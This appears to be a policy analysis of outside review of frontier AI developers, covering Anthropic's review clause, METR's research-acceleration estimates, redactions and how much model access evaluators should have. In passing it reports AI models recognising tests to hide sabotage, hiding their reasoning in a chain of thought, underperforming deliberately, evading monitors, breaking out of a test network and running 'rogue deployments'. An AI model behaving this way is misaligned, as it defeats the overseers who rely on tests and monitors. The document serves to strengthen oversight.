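The clause gives reviewers a report but no right to run the model, see the raw test results or interview staff. Anthropic expects to spend "some time" answering their questions. The clause applies only to Risk Reports. When Anthropic finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risk, it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days, but that analysis needs no outside review.

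### How Anthropic defines the research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate at which overall capabilities improve.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by *g*, a year at double the rate multiplies it by *g*². In Anthropic's example, a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms give

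*g* = 3 × 3 = 9

*g*² = 81

Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily have this effect, since twice as much research doesn't always produce twice as much progress.

The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI help and the fastest such rate it has observed over at least three model generations. Research automation must also plausibly account for much of the change, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that AI help that only offset a slowdown elsewhere would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without it.

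### Whether review is now mandatory

On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The words "observe or expect" allow this, so Anthropic could declare the threshold met before it had a model able to replace its researchers.

It is less clear whether the statement makes external review mandatory. The review clause depends on whether a model has crossed the threshold, but the acceleration test measures the pace of progress across many models. On the more natural reading, the models now speeding up Anthropic's research count as highly capable, so the next Risk Report would need external review if it were significantly redacted. But Anthropic could argue that its statement rested on future models, so the duty begins only when a report covers those models.

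The policy's table of thresholds supports the first reading. Anthropic lists Risk Reports "subject to external review" among the measures it promises for automated research, with no condition about redactions. However, Anthropic states in a footnote that the table only summarises commitments made elsewhere, which weakens this evidence.

Review of the August report was not mandatory under either reading, because Anthropic published it before declaring the threshold met. The trust could have requested a review but had not when Mowshowitz discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR still reviewed two sections of the August report by agreement with Anthropic.

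The next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, is the first for which review could be mandatory. In October, Anthropic named METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as its current evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). One or more of them seem likely to do the review.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration

In its most extensive work at Anthropic, METR did much more than read a Risk Report. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and forecasts for a future model. But they did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves, as Brinsa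 (2026) noted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. In its main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions about the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

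Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They relied partly on evidence they could not publish.

Access to internal data changed even the published estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that someone who saw only the public models could attribute the change to one unusually large jump with the first Mythos model. The later internal models made that explanation much harder to defend and raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

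METR then tried to work out how much of the acceleration came from AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. If that guess is right and the rate has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher average estimate in informal Slack polls, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The two figures also measure different things, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait for the training run to finish.

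These results make Anthropic's later statement plausible, but they don't prove it met the threshold. METR's plausible range includes rates well below double. METR also warned that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger. Anthropic's policy guards against this by requiring a comparison with its fastest extended period without significant AI help.

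### The disagreement over the August report

In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to Brinsa, METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

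A factor of 1.97 is less than two, so the public sentence was consistent with that figure, but it made the company sound further below two than the private version did. METR could object only because it had read both versions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR later wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed too. Her opinion could not trigger a mandatory review, because under the policy only Anthropic's own conclusion can do so.

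METR published its review on 5 November, 113 days after the date the review referred to. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old rate, it made about as much progress in those 113 days as it would previously have made in seven and a half months. By the time readers could see an outsider's view of the July models, Anthropic had probably moved well beyond them.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to say when a redaction affected its findings, and it listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks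 and forecasts.

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to move faster.

His second reason is also a safety argument, because helping rivals speed up AI research could bring forward the dangers that the threshold is meant to address. But the redactions cover the evidence that outsiders most need to judge the November statement. Anthropic relied on forecasts when it said it had met the threshold, and those forecasts are confidential. Another question under the policy is whether progress is likely to accelerate further, which depends partly on the bottlenecks. METR has seen evidence on both questions, so other outsiders must rely on its judgement.

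Another weakness of the rule on significant redactions is that a company can leave evidence out of a report without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, notes that the company relied substantially on unpublished tests and an internal survey. The Risk Report summarised the survey. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions, and METR did not review whether leaving out the underlying material was appropriate.

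Anthropic decides whether a report is significantly redacted by looking at what the redactions remove. A report that only briefly summarized the most important evidence might therefore avoid mandatory review, even if readers could check very little of it. Anthropic could close this gap by applying the same test to anything important that the report leaves out, even if it never appeared in a draft.

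### Earlier reviews and their terms

METR has reviewed Anthropic's evidence several times, and the material it received varied widely.

| Published | Subject | What METR worked from |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, and other material |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, other non-public material and METR's own tests |
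| May 2026 | Automated research, February Risk Report | The report, non-public material and outside evidence, including METR's own tests |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment, August Risk Report | Anthropic's internal version of the report only |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated research, August Risk Report | Private version of the report, internal data and interviews |

The first review was a pilot, which METR described in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR said at the time that its practices would not be robust against a developer trying to game the review. In the second review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to carry out dangerous sabotage, and could also draw on its own measurements of the length of software tasks the model could complete.

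The October 2026 review was much more limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the text. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments.

Anthropic announced different terms for future work on 15 October, when it began giving a METR team what it called "employee-like access". Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reported that the team's six members had company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff. Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes, but it can still require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.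 METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

These terms are stronger than the review clause, in which Anthropic promises neither office space nor internal tools. They are also stronger than the terms of the November assessment, which allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. If Anthropic limits its redactions to the narrow categories, readers should see more of the evidence in future reviews. But estimates of algorithmic progress are as useful to a rival as details of architecture, so how much more readers see depends largely on how Anthropic defines the categories.

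### How independent the reviewers are

Better access doesn't give METR any power over Anthropic. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it is not, because METR is too small, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compared this with the rules for accountants, who would normally have a conflict of interest if they had dated or lived with the people they were auditing.

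Anthropic's review clause already rules out people with current relationships of that kind. It doesn't mention friends, former partners or people considering a job at the company. During the November assessment, one METR team member had been discussing a role with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague without that conflict to check the person's work.

METR's closeness to Anthropic has not so far stopped it from criticising the company. It said the August report could have been clearer about the acceleration and that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement more than was ideal. Its review of the February report was harsher. But METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and readers can't know what it might have written without that worry.

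Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. Midway through the November assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR could disclose that the check had been dropped but could not insist on finishing it. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who can usually demand the records.

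A legislature could also demand the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers might then see the evidence without the company's consent, though they would need people with METR's expertise to interpret it.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the promised auditors

OpenAI's framework lets its Safety Advisory Group ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence it is reviewing. The experts may specialize in a field such as biology rather than in AI. Their opinion could help because the group considers it before making a recommendation, which comes before OpenAI's leadership decides. But the group doesn't have to consult experts, even for a Critical model, and OpenAI doesn't promise to publish what they say.

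OpenAI promises to publish the results of its tests for major releases, with its reasons for going ahead. It may redact or summarise this information to protect safety or intellectual property. Unlike Anthropic, it does not require an outsider to read the full version when redactions are heavy.

OpenAI has nevertheless asked for such reviews. In October 2025, METR published a summary of its recommendations on OpenAI's experiments with the open-weight model gpt-oss, including how OpenAI had responded. The review covered OpenAI's methods, and the framework did not require it.

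Google DeepMind promises less. It aims to inform governments only about serious risks that it hasn't mitigated, and it may not inform anyone else. If it decides that its safeguards have dealt with a risk, it may not tell even governments, though outsiders would want to check that decision. Google writes a safety case before releasing a model above a capability threshold, and a reviewer could read it, but Google doesn't commit to showing it to anyone outside the company.

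The White House Accord on Super Intelligence may soon make these differences matter less. Companies that signed the accord in September 2026 pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and three other companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

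"Auditor" could mean several different jobs. Anthropic's policy already provides for a third party to check, about once a year, whether the company followed its main procedures. That reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published a Risk Report on time without judging whether the report's conclusions were right. If the new auditors do similar work, they will provide a check that researchers outside Google and OpenAI currently lack, but they won't replace METR or an evaluator who tests models. The pledge is also voluntary, so a company might be able to replace an auditor it finds too demanding.

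### When the company's tests may be misleading

A company might argue that outsiders don't need to run a dangerous model if a trusted reviewer can read all the evidence about it, and for some questions it would be right. METR could estimate Anthropic's acceleration without prompting an unreleased model, because prompting one would reveal little about how quickly the company was improving all of its models. Running the models would mainly have let METR check the benchmark scores.

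In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and poorly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

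METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. METR could tell from the documents that Anthropic's argument was weak, but to find out whether the conclusion was true, it needed evidence from people who had used the model.

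Opus 4.6 was already publicly available, so METR could test it without special permission. A reviewer who found the same flaws in a company's evidence about an internal model could report that the evidence was inadequate, but could not tell whether the model was safe.

The problem is harder when a model can recognise tests. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, one of the listed limitations is that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Imagine a reviewer who reads that a model committed sabotage in 2 of 1,000 test runs. She suspects that it behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *r* of the tests, and sabotages real work at a rate *b*, the rate she sees in the report is

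*s* = (1 − *r*) × *b*

so the rate in real work is

*b* = *s* / (1 − *r*)

Here *s* is 0.2%. If the model recognises half the tests, it sabotages 0.4% of real work, but if it recognises 99% of them, it sabotages 20%. The same line in the report is consistent with both rates, and the difference could determine whether the company should use the model at all.

More documents would help her estimate *r*. With the raw reasoning from all 1,000 runs, she could count how often the model wrote that it suspected a test. That count would be a minimum, since the model can suspect a test without writing it down. Records of real internal use would be better evidence, but only if the company's monitors catch sabotage there, because if the model can evade the monitors, those records will look reassuring too.

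If she had access to the model, she could build new tests from ordinary work and see whether more realistic tasks produced more sabotage. Access to its activations would also let her look for a pattern that appears when the model suspects a test, then repeat the original runs with that pattern suppressed. Neither experiment would be conclusive, because the model might recognise the new tests too, and suppressing the pattern might change its behaviour for other reasons. But if sabotage rose from 0.2% to 5%, she would know that the company's figure was misleading, which she could not have established as directly by reading.

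Anthropic could fix this in its review clause without giving every reviewer unlimited use of an internal model. A reviewer who explains in writing why she distrusts a particular result could have the right to choose an experiment to test her objection. Anthropic's staff could run it while she watched, and she could publish the outcome subject to the usual redactions.

METR's embedded team may already be able to do this, since it has roughly the same tools as Anthropic's risk staff. But Anthropic could end that arrangement without breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits it only to giving reviewers a report and some answers to their questions.

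## Should outside access shrink as capability rises?

If Anthropic ended METR's embedded work, it might explain that its models had become too dangerous to share. None of the three frameworks sets out that argument in full, but a company that wanted to make it would need four premises:

1. Deeper access creates more chances for someone to steal, leak or misuse a model.
2. Each incident does more harm as the model becomes more capable.
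3. The research value of access rises more slowly than that harm.
4. No arrangement keeps most of the value while removing most of the risk.

Access is worth granting when

*V* > *p* × *H*

Here *V* is the harm that outsiders' findings would prevent, *p* is the chance that their access leads to an incident, and *H* is the harm the incident would do. A more capable model raises *H*, but it can also raise *V*, because finding a hidden flaw matters more when the model can break into company networks. If *V* and *H* both become ten times as large, the case for access is as strong as before. To justify reducing access, the company therefore has to show that *V* has grown less than *H* and that it can't lower *p*, not just that the model is more dangerous.

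### What can go wrong with deeper access

Hurel and colleagues make the most detailed case that deeper access is riskier, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from frontier AI companies. They describe several ways access to a closed model can lead to harm. The simplest involve no attacker, such as someone leaving a file open by mistake. An attacker with some skill can jailbreak a model through ordinary prompts. Stealing a model or secretly altering it usually takes more skill and deeper access.

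An attacker can also steal an evaluator's password or use an account that nobody closed when the evaluation ended. Either gives the attacker all of the evaluator's access, and possibly a way to gain more. The attacker can then copy the model or use it to cause harm directly.

Their access–risk matrix rates each kind of access against each kind of danger. These are some of the ratings, with a dash where they gave none:

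| Access to | Theft of the model | Building a similar model | Jailbreaks | Harmful use | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Low |
| Internals, read only | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Internals, with changes | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Low | Medium | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Medium | Low | High |

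A High rating means that the access is a main route for the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. The ratings are not probabilities, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative.

They consider permission to change a model's internals the riskiest access overall, which supports the argument for shrinking access. But deeper access isn't always riskier. For jailbreaks, they rate prompting High and reading the internals only Medium. A company that withholds activations from researchers but lets thousands of customers send prompts therefore leaves the main route to a jailbreak open.

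There is also little evidence that outside evaluators have caused thefts or leaks. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the dangers are hypothetical and that their real examples don't necessarily involve evaluations. In the closest example, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. That is a good reason not to hand out copies, but a researcher who works through an interface has no copy to leak. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers stole a key to public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems, but METR believes they reached nothing sensitive either time.

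A defender of tighter access could reply that few outsiders have ever had deep access, so we should expect few incidents. The list of incidents also grows if it includes models that misbehave on their own, which Hurel and colleagues mostly leave out. Outside testing did harm this way in 2026, when an agent in one of AISI's tests acted against real people and organisations. Access therefore brings danger, but the danger depends at least as much on the test environment as on how far the researcher can see into the model.

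### How much worse an incident becomes

All three companies accept that incidents become more serious as models become more capable, since their frameworks call for stronger protection at higher thresholds. The RUSI matrix doesn't include capability, so prompting has the same ratings for Astra as for a much weaker model.

A more capable model can also leave less time to stop an incident, so a precaution that suits one generation of models may be too slow for the next. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes an automated system that escalates security alerts if nobody resolves them within 12 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra once broke into AISI's test network in under six hours. METR wrote this description in February, months before Astra's release, and METR's other defences might act sooner. But a thief using a version of Astra without safeguards could finish a similar attack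 before the 12 hours were up.

A company can cancel a stolen password and often block a known jailbreak, but it can't recall stolen weights. The most damaging kind of leak depends on the threshold. With a Critical cyber model, the main worry is that someone will use it without safeguards. Past an AI research threshold, a rival might gain more from learning how the company trains its models. Hurel and colleagues rate training data High for helping someone build a similar model, and prompting Low.

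Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work with several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. METR, for example, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. To address this, a company could let an evaluator prompt a model that speeds up AI research but withhold its training methods. With a Critical cyber model, sharing the documents and restricting the prompting might be safer.

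One argument for general secrecy is that attackers combine small pieces of information. Hurel and colleagues similarly warn that low-risk access can help an attacker prepare for something worse. This risk is a reason not to give one person every kind of access, but it doesn't justify cutting every kind at once.

### Whether research becomes more valuable too

None of the three frameworks claims that, as capability rises, the value of outside research grows more slowly than the harm an incident could cause. But a company acts as if this were true whenever it tightens outside researchers' access without offering a safer alternative. The argument for this view is that the company's own staff see more of the model and have more computing power. OpenAI's staff found new jailbreaks in Astra, while four outside firms found none that met the agreed criteria. If the staff can do the research, outsiders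 add only a second opinion, which may not become much more valuable as the model improves.

But tests that rely on a model's answers can become less informative as the model improves. OpenAI found signs of this when it replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Like AISI, OpenAI found that Astra controlled its chain of thought much better than Sol did. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the trivia question it was asked. Astra described a sunlit desk and a mug, then answered the question correctly.

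Anyone reading that chain of thought would learn nothing about how Astra reached its answer. OpenAI concluded that the field needs ways to audit models besides reading their reasoning, and is investigating methods based on activations. If written reasoning keeps getting less informative, access to a model's internals will become more valuable.

Not all of OpenAI's results point this way. Monitors that saw only the models' actions did better on average with Astra than with Sol, although flaws in some of the tests explain part of the difference. Astra also behaved better across the coding tasks, with 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. To check whether awareness of being tested explained this, OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model's reasoning showed such awareness, and Astra then had about 57% fewer flags. Awareness that Astra wrote down therefore doesn't explain the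 improvement, but awareness that didn't appear in its written reasoning still could.

Watching what a model does is still a good way to detect conspicuous harm, such as deleting a company's files, but a poor way to detect deliberate underperformance, which can look just like a genuine failure.

People can also read the same results in opposite ways. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites the findings of AISI and Apollo as strong evidence of misalignment. It suggests that OpenAI's safety training may have removed particular bad behaviours without removing their cause. OpenAI presents Astra as better aligned than Sol and takes the model's good results on unfamiliar tests as some evidence that the training generalised. More tests of the same kind are unlikely to settle the disagreement, but short fine-tuning runs or a look at the activations might,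 because they can reveal a habit the model has learned to hide.

Even slightly deeper access can help evaluators find rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 100,000 attempts, an evaluator needs about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator who can read the log-probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigns to each possible next word, could find it in a single attempt. This works less well when the answer depends on a long chain of thought, because the evaluator would still have to sample many chains. But Charnock and colleagues point out that this kind of access can partly make up for a short testing period.

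The company's staff could run all these experiments, but the company stands to lose more money from a bad result as the model becomes more capable, so an independent check matters more. The claim that research value lags is therefore the weakest part of the argument, at least for questions about hidden abilities and intentions.

### Three proposed levels of access

Charnock and colleagues suggest deeper access for models that are a bigger advance on earlier ones, which is nearly the opposite of shrinking access. They propose three access levels (ALs), each including everything in the one before.

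| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Prompts and answers, raw chain of thought, helpful-only versions, classifiers on or off | System prompt, main topics in the training data, safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, or new models with low risk |
| AL2, grey-box | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, sampling settings and classifier responses | Adds the company's test methods and the settings for the model's tools | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
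| AL3, white-box | Adds activations, gradients, custom loss functions and full access to the classifiers | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Very large jumps, especially when the release depends on the results |

Even AL1 requires more access than Astra's system card reports for any outside tester. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless think companies could clearly provide AL2, though they call AL3 experimental. They wrote that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not piloted white-box access on a closed model.

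If access depends on the size of the jump in capability, a minor update to a Critical model would qualify for AL1, even though the updated model would be at least as dangerous as the previous one. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's network in about a third of the time GPT-6 Astra needed, and a company might still call it an update. A better rule would also set a minimum level of access for any model above a threshold, however little it improves on the previous model.

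Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model, information and time separately, so a company can increase one without increasing the others. They warn that one can't fully replace another. For example, a complete description of the training data won't reliably reveal a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. An evaluator with white-box access but only three days would barely have time to use it.

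### Ways to make deep access safer

Nobody has shown that every safer arrangement fails. Of the three companies, Anthropic came closest to saying they all fail, in its old ASL-3 standard, which excluded insiders with access to the systems that process the weights. By contrast, Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably reduce most of the risk with methods other industries already use.

In on-site work, the outsider uses the company's computers in its offices. Hugging Face investigators have worked this way with frontier models at OpenAI, as has METR's team at Anthropic. A Redwood Research researcher also worked as a contractor at Anthropic to get employee-level access for experiments on Claude 3 Opus. Contracts like that make security easier, but they give the researcher a financial tie to the company.

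Companies have also offered outsiders fine-tuning, log-probabilities and sampling settings through their own interfaces. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes classifier scores, details of how their safeguards work and lists of known weaknesses. An interface that lets outsiders read a closed frontier model's activations is still a proposal.

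Secure enclaves are protected areas of a computer that keep their contents hidden even from the people who run the machine. An evaluator could load her private tests into one, and the company could load its model. Each would see only the results they had agreed to share, which would keep her tests out of the company's training data. This, too, is only a proposal for frontier models. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time, and that such tools need to become more efficient at large computations.

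They also mention zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. A company might use one to prove that a summary of activations came from the right model. This would address one of the main weaknesses of giving researchers only summaries, but it is also still a proposal for models of this size.

Under staged vetting, researchers start with limited access and earn more by passing checks and handling the model responsibly. OpenAI and Anthropic already run tiered programmes for security work, but the higher tiers reduce refusals without giving access to a model's internals. Hurel and colleagues propose tiers for evaluators based on security clearance or the scope of the test. The company would inspect an evaluator's security before granting access. Contracts could also protect researchers who act in good faith from legal claims.

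Evaluators can also reduce the risk. METR gives every unreleased model an animal code name such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating a model can see its answers. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews. METR's policy warns them not to confirm that it lacks access to a model, because a listener could work out by elimination which models it does have. These measures protect a company's secrets, but they wouldn't stop an agent from leaving its test environment, so evaluators also need isolated systems.

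In the RUSI list of controls, the developer is responsible for every technical control. A company therefore can't keep citing the lack of a safe interface as a reason to refuse access when only it can build one. If its security engineers have more urgent work, that justifies a delay, or a pilot with one or two research groups, but not a permanent refusal.

The safer arrangements reduce the value of access. Summaries limit what a researcher can explore, and a visitor with two weeks on site has less time than an employee. How much value remains will be uncertain until a company tries giving outsiders white-box access and reports what they could and couldn't do.

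### A worked comparison

A company with a fixed budget may have to choose between giving many outsiders shallow access and giving a few deep access. Commenters on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, an older LessWrong post, disagreed about which works better. One contrasted brief red-teaming by several people for about 10 hours each with expert test suites that take about 10,000 hours to develop. Another thought an open competition might find more than an organisation like METR, but would also teach many developers how to misuse AI.

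The following figures are invented. Assume a 20% chance that a model has a serious flaw its developer has missed, which will do 1,000 units of harm unless an outsider finds it. The company has three options:

- It gives 300 researchers shallow access. They have a 10% chance of finding the flaw if it exists, and a 3% chance of causing an incident that does 100 units of harm.
- It gives five researchers deep access. They have a 40% chance of finding the flaw and a 2% chance of causing an incident that does 2,000 units of harm.
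- It admits no outsiders, which prevents nothing and adds no risk.

The net benefit of deep access is

0.2 × 0.4 × 1,000 − 0.02 × 2,000 = 40

and the net benefit of shallow access is

0.2 × 0.1 × 1,000 − 0.03 × 100 = 17

| Invented scenario | 300 with shallow access | Five with deep access | No outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 17 | 40 | 0 |
| The flaw and the incidents both do ten times the harm | 170 | 400 | 0 |
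| Only the incidents do ten times the harm | −10 | −320 | 0 |
| Only the incidents do ten times the harm, but deep access goes through a secure interface | −10 | 20 | 0 |

The second scenario leaves the ranking unchanged, although the model is much more dangerous. In the third, research value has not risen, and shutting everyone out is best. The last scenario assumes that a secure interface cuts the chance of an incident with deep access from 2% to 0.2%, but also makes research harder, lowering the chance of finding the flaw from 40% to 30%. Deep access is then the best option again.

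The ranking of access options depends on how fast the harm from a missed flaw grows compared with the harm from an incident. If incidents become ten times as harmful and there is no secure interface, admitting nobody is best when a missed flaw becomes less than 1.5 times as harmful. Between 1.5 and about 6.2 times, shallow access for many people is best. Above that, deep access for a few is best.

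A company with enough money could also do both. If the two groups' chances of finding the flaw are independent, the starting figures give a 46% chance that at least one group finds it and a net benefit of 49.

Hurel and colleagues call for systematic data on how often the threats they list occur and how well the controls work. Without that data, the real probabilities are unknown, so a company that says the risk is too high and a researcher who says it is low are both guessing.

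### Four positions on a Critical model

Someone who accepts all four premises will want less access for everybody. Others would give deeper access to fewer people, which is roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic do now. Charnock and colleagues would increase access as models make larger advances. A fourth position is that extra secrecy is pointless when a rival or open model is equally capable. The frameworks' clauses on rivals are based on similar reasoning, but they cover safeguards and not researchers' access.

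OpenAI came close to cutting everyone's access when it shut down the prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in. The shutdown removed the danger of another escape, but it also limited what outsiders could investigate. The Decoder reported that METR wants investigators to be able to trace bad behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the company's fixes address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months, and it requires that someone can still run the model.

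A complete ban on outside testing wouldn't have changed Astra's Critical rating, because OpenAI's own tests were enough to justify it. But the public would have had only OpenAI's word for how capable the model was and how well its safeguards worked.

Deeper access for a few groups suits a Critical cyber model better. It limits the number of accounts that could launch an attack, and it made AISI's result possible. But the company chooses the groups, and their future access depends on its goodwill, as a commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected. A few groups will also think of fewer questions than many would. The company could address both problems by letting any researcher propose experiments for the approved groups to run, much as astronomers apply for time on shared telescopes. Someone outside the company would choose among the proposals.

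At the Critical threshold, it is reasonable for a company to give outside researchers more access as capability rises, if it is selective about what it increases. More time, more documents and summaries of activations would add little to anyone's ability to attack a network. Unlimited use of a version without safeguards would add a lot, so the company should reserve that for a few testers in isolated environments.

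The argument about rivals works only if the equally capable model is easy to obtain. If anyone can download it, an attacker has little reason to steal Astra. But if the rival keeps its model behind safeguards like Astra's, an attacker still gains a great deal from a leaked version of Astra that lacks those safeguards. The company would also need evidence that the other model is as capable, such as results for both models on the same AISI test.

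### The same positions past an AI research threshold

Cutting access for everybody is harder to defend when AI automates research. As models take over more of the work, fewer employees see each step and could notice that something is wrong. Excluding outsiders would remove another check.

Outsiders have already noticed a gap in Anthropic's argument about automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), published in May, objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated. Six months later, Anthropic cited the pace of progress when it said it had met its research threshold.

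Giving a few outsiders deep access has also worked here. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the four participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a group of agents running autonomously without people knowing. The fact that four rivals trusted the same evaluator with unreleased models at the same time doesn't prove the arrangement is safe, but it makes it harder for any of them to argue that such access is unworkable.

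Increasing access with capability would mean something different here than for a cyber model. Outside researchers mainly need documents and interviews to judge the pace of progress, but they need access to the models to judge the risk of sabotage. The company could give these jobs to separate groups, so that nobody learns both how it trains its models and how to get around their safeguards. Hurel and colleagues recommend a similar need-to-know rule.

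Having equally capable rivals is an especially poor reason for a company to be open about training. Two companies can progress at the same speed using different methods, and a leak would let one add the other's methods to its own. Results showing whether a model sabotages research would help a rival much less, so the company could share them with many more people.
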